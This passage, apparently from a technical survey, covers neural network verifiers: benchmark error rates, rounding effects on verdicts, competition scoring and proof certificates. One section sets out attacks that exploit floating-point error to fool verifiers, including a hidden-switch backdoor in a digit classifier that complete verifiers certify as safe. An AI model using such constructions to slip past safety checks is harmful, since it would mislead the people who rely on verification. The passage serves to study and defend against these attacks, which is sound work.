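When Manino and colleagues tested six verifiers on the first version of the benchmark in 2023, all six returned many wrong verdicts relative to correct ones. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) reports that the benchmark entered SV-COMP in November 2023, in time for the 2024 competition. Developers could study the programs beforehand, and they corrected many of the errors.

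The effect is clearest for ESBMC. Manino and colleagues ran its competition versions from nine years on NeuroCodeBench 2.0.

| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrong UNSAT | Wrong SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

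The jump in 2022 came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. The fault made ESBMC return UNSAT far too often, and its developers discovered it only when the first version of the benchmark appeared. The fault also raised the number of correct verdicts, because UNSAT is the correct verdict whenever the property holds.

In the 2021 row, ESBMC's competition version from that year returned UNSAT for 153 of the benchmark programs, and 34 of those verdicts were wrong. This error rate does not carry over to the ACAS Xu study, which used different settings and fixed-point numbers, but it shows that an UNSAT verdict from ESBMC at that time needed outside confirmation. For property 1, nnenum and Neurify provide that confirmation for the real-valued networks.

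NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined SV-COMP for the 2026 competition, which evaluated 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). Manino and colleagues report that some tools improved on the neural network programs, but less than after the first version of the benchmark. ESBMC returned no wrong verdicts in 2026 but solved half as many programs as the year before.

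The competition's overall rankings are a poor guide to performance on neural networks. SV-COMP (2026) lists CPAchecker first and a version of ESBMC second in the category that includes the neural network programs, but that category also covers many other kinds of software. CPAchecker's 2024 version had solved only 37 of the 912 neural network programs.

### Conflicts and shared errors

If CBMC returns SAT for a network and Marabou returns UNSAT, CBMC may well be wrong, because 121 of its 426 SAT verdicts in the benchmark were wrong. Of the eight tools, only CBMC and ESBMC provide a full counterexample with each SAT verdict, which the user can test on the network.

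Agreement between software verifiers can be just as misleading. On the maths functions, CBMC and Pinaka each reported false violations in 33 of the 42 programs where the property holds, so both tools must have given the same wrong verdict on at least 24 programs. The same calculation for activation functions gives at least 25 more. A study that compared only these two tools would have counted all 49 as agreements.

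Known answers are better evidence than agreement between verifiers because they reveal these shared errors. However, Manino and colleagues tested only software verifiers, so their results give no error rate for Marabou. The logical-formula networks would be suitable for testing Marabou because they were originally ONNX files, a common network format that Marabou can read, and their construction determines the correct verdict for real numbers too.

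## Why can two correct tools return different verdicts?

One tool can return SAT and another UNSAT, and both can be correct, because they may have solved different mathematical problems. A network file and a written property don't specify how to round numbers, what order to add them in, how to scale the inputs or how to handle a tie, and any one of these choices can reverse the verdict. In ordinary trained networks, rounding matters only when an output is extremely close to a limit, but researchers have built networks in which rounding changes the output completely.

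### SoftSign near 15

SoftSign is an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. Over the real numbers, a larger input never gives a smaller output. Manino and colleagues show that this property fails in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the usual default in machine learning libraries.

A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 8 and 16 the gap is 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095, and between 16 and 32 it is twice that. For an input just above 15, the denominator is just above 16, where half of the sums have no exact 32-bit value and the computer has to round them up or down. The table shows the calculation for 15 and the next three 32-bit numbers.

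| Input | Input plus 1, rounded | Output over the reals | 32-bit output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000095 | 16 | 0.9375000037 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.9375000075 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.9375000112 | 0.93749994 |

The denominator rounds down in the second row, which makes the output too large, and rounds up in the fourth, which makes the output too small. Manino and colleagues use the first and last rows as their counterexample, in which the input rises from 15 to 15.00000286102294921875 and the output falls from 0.9375 to 0.937499940395355224609375.

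A correct verifier for real arithmetic therefore returns UNSAT, and a correct verifier for the C code returns SAT. Neither has a bug.

### Real, floating-point and fixed-point numbers

The small network from the earlier sections, which computes the absolute value of its input, gives the same outputs in 32-bit arithmetic as over the reals. One of its two hidden outputs is always 0, and changing a sign or adding 0 needs no rounding.

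A coarser number format can change a tool's verdict. Take inputs from 0 to 1 and the property that the output never lies between 0.33 and 0.34. Over the reals the verdict is SAT, with 1/3 as a counterexample, and 32-bit numbers also include many values in that range. The 2021 ESBMC study used a fixed-point format in which every number is a multiple of 1/16. No multiple falls in the range (the nearest are 0.3125 and 0.375), so the verdict is UNSAT. But if the tool also rounds the property's limits to the nearest 1/16, both become 0.3125 and the verdict is SAT again, with a counterexample that violates the rounded property but not the original.

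Rounding the weights can have a larger effect. Suppose a node adds 50 inputs, each equal to 1 and with a weight of 0.03, so the sum is 1.5. Rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/16, each weight becomes 0, so the fixed-point node outputs 0. A property that limits the output to at most 1 therefore fails for the original node and holds for the rounded one. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that even verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones, which use low-precision numbers like these.

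### The order of addition

In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A property that requires the sum to be at most 0.6 fails with the first grouping and holds with the second.

Software that runs neural networks chooses the order of arithmetic operations for speed. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran the same convolutional layer using five implementations that PyTorch offers on CPUs and GPUs. The five usually had different rounding errors. One of them, Winograd convolution, is faster than the others but less accurate.

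Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which, as Roy and colleagues note, has no formal definition of what a network computes, so the network file cannot be used to settle which verdict is right. In 2024 a working group began writing a definition for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

Adding layers to encode a property adds operations that can also introduce rounding error. For example, the construction described earlier computes the larger of two scores as a + ReLU(b − a). If a is −1 and b is 10⁻⁹, the result over the reals is 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, b − a rounds to 1 and the result is 0, so a small positive score becomes tied with zero.

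### Scaled inputs and rounded constants

The ACAS Xu networks do not take a distance in feet directly. The user first subtracts a mean and divides by a range. A network file on the code-hosting site auro.re gives 19,791.091 and 60,261 for these constants. The minimum distance in property 1 then becomes

(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6,

which probably explains why the property has such an odd limit.

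The verification platform CAISAR uses 19,791.0 as the mean in its ACAS Xu definitions. With that constant, the same distance becomes 0.6000015, and a network input of 0.6 represents 55,947.6 feet. The difference of 0.091 feet, or about 3 centimetres, does not matter for an aircraft, but a violation that occurs only in that strip falls within only one of the two queries.

The outputs need scaling too. With the file's output mean of about 7.519 and range of about 373.95, property 1's limit of 1500 becomes about 3.991. A user who compares the unscaled output with 1500 is testing a limit of about 561,000, which is far easier to meet. Properties 2 to 4 are unaffected because they only compare scores with each other, and the same constants apply to all five scores. Only some of the versions in circulation need this scaling, as MathWorks notes, so the name "ACAS Xu network 2_2" does not fully identify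 a file.

### Ties

Suppose a classifier has two scores. Score A is the output of the small network, score B is always 0.5, and the input ranges from 0 to 0.5. The property is that the classifier chooses class B. At an input of 0.5 the scores are equal, so the verdict depends on whether the tool counts a tie as a violation.

| Definition of a violation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A ≥ B | SAT |
| A > B | UNSAT |
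| The program picks class A, and ties go to the class listed first (A) | SAT |
| The program picks class A, and ties go to the class listed first (B) | UNSAT |

The same problem affects the edges of the input region. DNNV is a verification framework with its own property language, and its documentation defines local robustness with strict bounds. These bounds exclude an input exactly ε away from the original, which Katz and colleagues allow in their robustness tests. With a centre of 0.25 and ε = 0.25, strict bounds exclude the input 0.5, and all four definitions in the table then give UNSAT.

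### Tolerances

Solvers that use floating-point arithmetic usually treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, and the query is whether the small network can output at least 1.0000005 for inputs from 0 to 1. The exact answer is UNSAT, because the output never exceeds 1. But the solver may return SAT with an input and output of 1, because that output is only 0.0000005 too small.

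This verdict is correct for the relaxed problem. Running the network on the reported input gives an output of 1, which shows the difference. But two tools with different tolerances can disagree on such a query even if they share every other setting.

### Copying the property

The table of properties in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives the intruder's speed in property 4 as 0 to 400 feet per second, while Katz and colleagues give 700 to 800. These ranges do not overlap, so a verdict for one gives no information about the other. The table correctly gives 0 to 400 for property 5, so someone may have copied the wrong row. The code takes its limits from a separate function, so the error may affect only the table.

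The example also multiplies every score by −1, so the highest score determines the advisory instead of the lowest. Property 1 then requires a score of at least −1500 rather than at most 1500. The verdict stays the same if the user changes both the network and the property. Suppose the original network gives COC a score of 0.1 and the other advisories 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. COC has the lowest score, so the network advises it, which property 3 forbids. If the user applies the new wording, "COC must not be the highest", to the original scores, they appear to satisfy the property.

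In the same example, the method MathWorks used proved property 2 on network 1_7, as nnenum and Neurify had, whereas Reluplex returned SAT there in the 2023 study. MathWorks's results matched nnenum's on all 43 networks that the method decided. The disagreement with Reluplex could still come from a different search region or an error in the Reluplex run.

### Attacks on verified networks

An attacker can exploit the difference between the network that a verifier analyses and the one that a computer runs. Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer encoding to Gurobi. They used two small image classifiers and the five PyTorch implementations mentioned above. The attack has three steps:

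1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove that no allowed change alters its class.
2. Find the allowed image that comes closest to changing class.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels until rounding errors change the class.

Attempts to make a running network produce a violation that MIPVerify had ruled out succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The cases covered 32 images from each of two datasets on each of five implementations. Winograd convolution accounted for 32 of the successes.

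CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses relaxed bounds, did not wrongly certify any of the darkened images. Its bounds were too loose to prove robustness so close to the limit, although it did prove robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images. Jia and Rinard then designed a network specifically to fool it. One class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷. The other class's score is always 0 in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can push it above the first. The network multiplies both scores by 10⁷ at the end so that they look like ordinary scores.

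Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, produced a much larger change in the output. The central node of their network computes

ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge weight such as 10¹⁷ and B is 1 for every input up to 0.5. For those inputs the correct value is 1. Near 10¹⁷, however, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 16 apart. If the computer adds the 1 before it subtracts ω, the 1 disappears and the node outputs 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last, so it gets the correct value and assigns these inputs to a different class from the inputs above 0.5.

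Zombori and colleagues asked MIPVerify whether the class could change anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct answer is SAT, but MIPVerify returned UNSAT for all 8,500 combinations of settings they tried with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK).

They then used this node as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. If pixels can change by up to 0.1, every test image has a version that the network misclassifies. But MIPVerify reported an error rate of 4.38%, the same as for the network without the switch.

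In less systematic tests, they tried four other verifiers. ReluVal did not wrongly return "safe" for the simple network, and it could not process the digit classifier. Neurify, nnenum and RefinePoly did wrongly return "safe" for the digit classifier, though RefinePoly did so for only 33 of 980 images. Neurify and nnenum provided much of the support for the ACAS Xu verdicts discussed earlier, but this result casts little doubt on those verdicts because the ACAS Xu networks came from ordinary training rather than from an attacker.

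Neither study tested Marabou or Reluplex. Zombori and colleagues also propose a defence, changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This leaves normal accuracy unchanged, but the two huge terms no longer cancel exactly. The switch stopped working in about half of the altered networks. In one network where it still worked, MIPVerify found violations for 98.3% of the images.

More accurate arithmetic in the verifier does not remove the problem, because a network can be built to behave differently depending on the arithmetic used to run it. Suppose a node adds 1, 2⁻³⁰ and −1 in that order, and the next layer multiplies the result by 2³⁰. The final value is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 2⁻³⁰ is lost to rounding in the first addition. An attacker could use this value to switch on behaviour that appears in only one of the two formats. A verifier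 that uses exact real arithmetic would also get 1, so it would miss anything that happens only in the 32-bit version.

### Does the output have to be close to a limit?

For their first attack, Jia and Rinard had to darken each image until it was almost on a decision boundary, and they still failed in about three-quarters of the cases. This fits a common reply to these attacks, that rounding errors are too small to change a verdict unless an output is already very close to a boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* went further and found violations around unaltered test images, inside the distance that a verifier had certified as safe.

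Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the reply more directly, using a certifier that uses exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. The certifier computes an upper limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change. If the winning score leads by 0.5 and the lead can shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance, moving the input by 0.3 or less cannot change the class. The computed limit is usually higher than the true maximum, so one might expect the extra margin to absorb rounding errors.

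For three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally test, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at larger distances, between 0.0004 and 0.009.

Murray then altered the networks. In the digit classifier, he added one million to every node in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.01 to a million has no effect. Rounding therefore removes much of the detail in the scores. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%.

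| Altered network | Certified test images with a known violation | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 204 | 2.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums because the search can miss violations. They cover unaltered test images at the usual distances, and the certifier's calculations involve no rounding. Murray did not test Marabou either.

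The reply is therefore a reasonable assumption for networks trained in the ordinary way in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. It fails for networks that an attacker has designed, and it does not cover coarse fixed-point formats, such as the one that turned 1.5 into 0 in the earlier example. Whether it holds depends on the size of the rounding error compared with the distance to the limit, and a verifier that reasons only about real numbers does not measure that error.

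Adding an arbitrary safety margin does not solve this. Jia and Rinard warn that a user who verifies a network for changes of 0.1 and then claims robustness only for 0.09999 still has no guarantee. Murray instead calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the allowed region and adds that amount to the lead the winning score must have. His certifier rejected every certificate for which he had found a violation. It also certified fewer images, but the drop was small except on CIFAR-10.

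### When does a conflict prove that one tool is wrong?

Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher has to confirm that both tools shared:

- the same network file, with the same weights after any conversion
- the same kind of numbers, and for floating-point or fixed-point numbers, the same format, rounding rule and order of operations
- the same input region in the network's own units, including the scaling constants and any limits that a tool added
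- the same negated property, including its treatment of ties and whether the highest or lowest score wins
- tolerances too small to affect the answer

VNN-LIB 2.0 requires a query to state a number type for each input and output, either `real` or a machine format such as `float32`, and does not allow comparisons between values of different types. Each tool reads the ONNX version from the network file, and Roy and colleagues recommend recording both that version and the VNN-LIB version, which researchers sometimes omit. A `float32` label still does not fix the order of addition, which depends on the missing definition of ONNX.

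Tools that use different arithmetic can still contradict each other if the reported violation is larger than rounding could cause. Suppose a tool for real numbers proves that a score never exceeds 1500, and a tool for 32-bit code reports an allowed input with a score of 1600. If rounding can change the score by at most 0.01, the two verdicts cannot both be correct, though they could be if the reported score were 1500.001.

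The published conflict on ACAS Xu network 2_2 does not yet meet these conditions, because Naseer and colleagues do not say what kind of numbers FANNet+ used for its inputs or what unit the printed bearing is in. Until someone compares the actual queries, the SAT verdict from FANNet+ and the UNSAT verdict from Reluplex and Marabou may be correct answers to different problems.

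## How are wrong verdicts found, and how can a verdict be checked?

Running the network once can confirm a SAT verdict, but confirming an UNSAT verdict requires a proof, which most verifiers do not produce. Researchers usually discover a wrong UNSAT verdict when another tool finds a valid counterexample or when they have planted a violation in the network. Marabou can produce proofs of its UNSAT verdicts. When its developers tested this on the ACAS Xu networks, a small checking program accepted more than 99.99% of about 1.46 million pieces of proof, and an SMT solver confirmed the rest.

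### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample is valid if the input lies inside the allowed region and the network's output for that input violates the property. Checking the first condition only requires comparing the input with the region's bounds, and the point printed for property 4 on network 2_2 fails this check. Checking the second depends slightly on the software that runs the network, because programs round differently.

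VNN-COMP used to allow for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke a constraint by less than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem. For example, the small network's output never exceeds 1 for inputs from 0 to 1, so UNSAT is correct for a query that requires an output of at least 1.00005. But a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the input limits would allow an input of 1.00005, which produces that output, so SAT would also count as correct.

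The 2026 rules apply no tolerance to the input. The organisers run each reported input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and score the result as follows.

| Input | Output in the organisers' run | Points | Can it prove another tool's UNSAT wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the region | violates the property | 10 | yes |
| inside the region | misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ | 10 | no |
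| inside the region | misses a violation by more than 10⁻⁴ | −150 | no |
| outside the region | any | −150 | no |

In the example, an input of 1 falls in the second row because its output is only 0.00005 too low. A tool that reports this input gets full points even though its answer is wrong, and a tool that correctly returns UNSAT also gets full points. Ladner and colleagues accept this so that tools do not lose points over small rounding differences. They also note that specifying which software to use makes borderline results repeatable, but other software may still give a different result.

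### How the competition settles conflicts

In 2021, tools did not have to supply counterexamples, so the organisers had nothing to replay when two tools disagreed. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes two substitutes, a vote among the tools and a method called odd-one-out, which treated an answer as wrong only if a single tool disagreed with all the others. If only two tools finished and their answers differed, the instance did not count. The organisers considered both methods imperfect because the tool that disagreed might be right.

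The competition introduced a standard format for counterexamples in 2022, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). That year, α,β-CROWN returned SAT on an instance but supplied its counterexample only after the competition had ended. The tool received a penalty even though the instance turned out to be SAT, according to a footnote in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

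The 2023 rules, which Brix and colleagues describe, gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. The same values applied in 2025 and 2026. The organisers use only the input from each counterexample file and calculate the output themselves, because some tools omitted the output or gave a value that differed from ONNX Runtime's.

These rules test SAT answers directly and UNSAT answers only indirectly. An UNSAT answer counts as correct unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so if every tool misses a violation, those that returned UNSAT still score points. The rules also do not require a proof. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 entry from NNV included a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

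### Penalties in 2026

The organisers count wrong answers together with SAT answers that lack a valid counterexample. The table covers the main track of the 2026 competition, and its last column lists the benchmarks on which each tool lost points.

| Tool | Correct answers | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | soundnessbench |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | – |
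| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | safenlp (86), soundnessbench (8) |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | – |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | sat_relu |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | – |
| Act | 1,558 | 10 | dist_shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | sat_relu |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | safenlp (54), malbeware (2), cersyve (1), ACAS Xu (1) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | cgan |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks |

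Agate is an unfinished tool, and most of its penalties probably do not reflect wrong verdicts. On ACAS Xu, it was penalised on 46 of the 47 instances with a violation and on none of the 139 without one. This suggests that it usually detected the violation but did not supply a counterexample that the organisers could accept.

The other 12 tools gave 24,126 correct answers and received 180 penalties, an error rate of about 0.7%. On NeuroCodeBench 2.0, 22% of the software verifiers' verdicts were wrong. The two rates are measured differently, because NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has known answers, while the competition can miss a wrong UNSAT.

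A few errors can outweigh many correct answers. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 safenlp instances correctly, but its 86 penalties left it with −3,270 points on that benchmark. Vibecheck, which its developers call "vibe-coded" (written largely by prompting an AI model), came second overall with no penalties.

Marabou did not enter the competition in 2025 or 2026, and its best-documented error comes from 2023. The error concerns vision transformers, a type of image network that multiplies computed values together and uses functions other than ReLU. For these networks, Marabou calculated bounds and then passed the whole problem to Gurobi, which sometimes reported that no solution existed where the developers expected a counterexample. The competing α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem, and Marabou's developers were still looking for a fix at the time of the 2023 report.

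### The disputed ACAS Xu verdicts

The 2026 results are also relevant to the three disputed SAT verdicts from the studies of Reluplex and FANNet+. Ladner and colleagues number the ACAS Xu instances without naming them, but the order is clear. If the list goes through the 45 networks once for each of the first four properties, the violations fall exactly where nnenum found them in 2020.

| Instance | Disputed SAT verdict | Tools returning UNSAT in 2026 | Tools returning SAT in 2026 |
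|---|---|---|---|
| Property 4, network 2_2 | FANNet+, 2023 | 11 | 0 |
| Property 2, network 1_7 | Reluplex, 2023 | 9 | 0 |
| Property 2, network 3_3 | possibly Reluplex, 2017 | 5 | 0 |
| Property 2, network 4_2 | possibly Reluplex, 2017 | 6 | 0 |

The 2017 total implies a SAT verdict on at least one of the two networks in the last two rows. In 2020, nnenum was the only tool to return UNSAT for them, but several others now do too. A search region with different limits could still explain the Reluplex results on property 2.

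Judging from the same list, Act's three ACAS Xu penalties appear to fall on properties 5, 9 and 10. The negations of these properties all contain an "or", and a mistake in handling it would explain all three penalties. The penalty for nnenum falls on property 2 of network 1_5, where its 2020 version had found a violation. Either the newer version missed the violation or its counterexample failed the organisers' check.

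### Why a majority vote is weak evidence

Eleven UNSAT verdicts on network 2_2 are weaker evidence than eleven independent checks would be, because some of the tools share developers, methods or software. Stony Brook University produced both nnenum and Vibecheck, and Vanderbilt University produced both NNV and n2v. Two of the papers behind α,β-CROWN are also listed among Bright's foundations. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best-performing tools all use the same general approach, which calculates linear bounds on a GPU and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Several tools also rely on Gurobi for part of the work.

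Suppose three tools each miss a particular kind of violation 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a million cases. If they all use the same faulty routine, they miss it together once in a hundred cases, and the second and third verdicts add nothing to the first. Nobody has measured where between these extremes a real group of tools falls.

Voting can also mark the only correct tool as wrong. If four tools share a fault that hides a violation and a fifth finds it, both of the 2021 methods would penalize the fifth. Replaying the counterexample avoids this, since a valid counterexample proves the violation no matter how many tools return UNSAT.

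### Planting violations

Replay helps only if some tool finds the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this limitation by training each network to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance, while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly. Many verifiers first run a quick search for counterexamples. On these networks that search usually fails, so the verifier has to attempt a proof. Since a violation is known to exist, any UNSAT verdict is wrong. The benchmark's creators can also keep the chosen inputs secret from the tools' developers.

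The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The networks include fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs, with ReLU and two smooth activation functions. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Huan Zhang, one of its creators, also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.

These results show that the bugs exist, but not how often verifiers err on ordinary networks. The test networks are trained to have isolated violations surrounded by correct behaviour. Such violations are hard to find and may be rare in other networks. The method also cannot detect false alarms, though replaying the reported counterexamples does.

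The 2026 competition included 60 instances from a version of this benchmark. The property holds in at least 14 of them, so a tool could not assume that every instance had a violation.

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
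| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

CORA found no violations but made no errors, because it left the instances with violations undecided. NeuralSAT decided more instances and was penalised for eight of its answers. It proved all 14 properties known to hold, so nearly all of its penalties must come from instances with a violation.

After finding a wrong verdict, developers have to find its cause, which is difficult when the network has hundreds of ReLUs. Delta debugging is a general technique for shrinking an input that triggers a fault in a program. It removes parts of the input and keeps each removal if the fault still occurs. DelBugV applies delta debugging to neural network verifiers.

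For example, a verifier might return UNSAT for a 300-ReLU network with a known, valid counterexample. A developer can remove one node at a time, checking after each removal that the smaller network still has a violation and that the verifier still returns UNSAT. If the error persists until only two nodes remain, the developer can follow the whole calculation by hand.

### What a proof of UNSAT contains

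Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Its root is the original query, and it branches at every case split. Each branch ends in a leaf, where the search reached a contradiction, so the proof has to show that every leaf is impossible.

Within a leaf, the constraints are linear equations and bounds, which Isac and colleagues write as

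A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u,

where V lists the variables, A holds the coefficients of the equations, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds. A version of a classical theorem, the Farkas lemma, states that exactly one of two things is true. Either some V satisfies all the constraints, or there is a list of multipliers w for which wᵀ·A·V is negative for every V within the bounds.

The multipliers form the proof. The checker multiplies each equation by its number in w and adds the results. Each equation sets an expression equal to 0, so the sum of the multiplied expressions must also equal 0. If the bounds force that sum to be negative, no solution exists. Finding suitable multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

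Before a split, the equations alone do not connect a ReLU's output to its input, so the proof also needs steps that use the ReLU to derive one bound from another. Marabou records these steps as lemmas. In their later work on PICID, Isac and colleagues describe a lemma as having a causing bound, such as "the input is at most 1", and a derived bound, such as "the output is at most 1". The lemma applies at the point in the tree where Marabou derived it and in every branch below. The checker rejects any lemma that does not follow one of a fixed list of ReLU rules.

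### A certificate for the small network

The unsatisfiable query from the section on Reluplex gives a complete example. The input ranges from −1 to 1, and the output must be at least 1.2. To keep the certificate readable, let x be the input, y the output, b₁ and b₂ the inputs of the two ReLUs, and f₁ and f₂ their outputs. The network then has three equations:

- E1: x − b₁ = 0
- E2: −x − b₂ = 0
- E3: f₁ + f₂ − y = 0

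The certificate splits on the first ReLU and needs one lemma in each branch.

| | First ReLU active | First ReLU inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the split | b₁ ≥ 0, and E4: b₁ − f₁ = 0 | b₁ ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0 |
| Causing bound | b₂ ≤ 0 | b₂ ≤ 1 |
| Its proof | E1 + E2 gives −b₁ − b₂ = 0 | E2 gives −x − b₂ = 0 |
| Derived bound | f₂ ≤ 0 | f₂ ≤ 1 |
| Multipliers at the leaf | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
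| Sum of the equations | x + f₂ − y = 0 | f₁ + f₂ − y = 0 |
| Largest possible left side | 1 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0 + 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |

In both branches, the left side must equal 0 but is at most −0.2, so neither branch has a solution and the query is UNSAT.

A checker can confirm this without repeating the search. It first compares the root with the query and confirms that the two branches cover both states of the first ReLU. It then checks each lemma against the permitted rules and calculates the sum at each leaf.

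A certificate can also be wrong when the verdict is right. If rounding changed the last multiplier in the active branch from 1 to 0, the sum would become x − b₁ + f₁ + f₂ − y. With f₁ at most 1, this expression could reach 0.8, so the multipliers would no longer prove that the branch has no solution, even though it has none. Isac and colleagues propose sending such a leaf to an SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic. If that solver also produces proofs, its proof can replace the faulty part of the certificate.

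### Recording the proof during the search

Marabou may tighten thousands of bounds before it reaches a contradiction, and many of them turn out not to matter. Storing a proof for each would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each list can be used to derive its bound directly from the bounds in the query, the splits and the lemmas.

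In the active branch, for example, Marabou might first use E1 to derive x ≥ 0 from b₁ ≥ 0, and then use E2 to derive b₂ ≤ 0 from x ≥ 0. It combines the multipliers from these steps into E1 + E2, which proves b₂ ≤ 0 from b₁ ≥ 0 in one step, rather than storing the two steps separately.

The memory needed depends on the number of variables times the number of equations, not on how many bounds the search tightens. For an ACAS Xu network with 610 variables and 305 equations, the verifier stores about 372,000 multipliers at any one time, not counting those for equations added by splits. The finished proof can be much larger because it keeps the multipliers for every leaf.

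### The ACAS Xu test

Isac and colleagues ran this version of Marabou on four properties of all 45 ACAS Xu networks. It returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and they checked the certificate for each UNSAT result.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Queries with an UNSAT verdict | 113 |
| Queries whose leaves all passed the first check | 97 |
| Leaves checked | over 1.46 million |
| Leaves that failed the first check | 77 |
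| Failed leaves that an SMT solver confirmed as UNSAT | 77 |

The SMT solver, cvc5, took less than 20 seconds on each failed leaf. Most of the 16 affected queries had only a few failed leaves. One had many more, perhaps because some of its equations had very small coefficients. All 77 failed leaves had wrong multipliers but no solution, so the test found no wrong verdict.

General SMT solvers did badly on whole ACAS Xu queries in 2017, but a leaf is far easier to solve because the splits have already fixed many of its ReLUs. Isac and colleagues suggest this as a general strategy, in which a fast verifier handles most of the query and a slower, exact solver handles the few parts where rounding causes trouble.

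Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. For the runs both with and without proofs, Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% does not include the slowdown from losing those methods.

Isac and colleagues do not list the 113 queries, but property 4 on network 2_2 is probably among them, because in the 2023 comparison Marabou also returned UNSAT on exactly 113 of 180 instances, including every instance of properties 3 and 4 that nnenum had found to hold. A published certificate for this query would be much better evidence against the SAT verdict from FANNet+ than another tool's UNSAT.

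### Checking the checker

A proof lets us trust the checker instead of the verifier, which is an improvement because the checker is much simpler. It walks through a tree, multiplies and adds, and never divides, which avoids one source of large rounding errors. But the checker can still have bugs, and rounding can still matter if the sum at a leaf is only slightly below zero, such as −10⁻¹⁵ rather than −0.2.

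*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) started work on a formally verified checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) continues this work in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The main theorem about the checker is that if it accepts the evidence for a contradiction, the corresponding network query has no solution.

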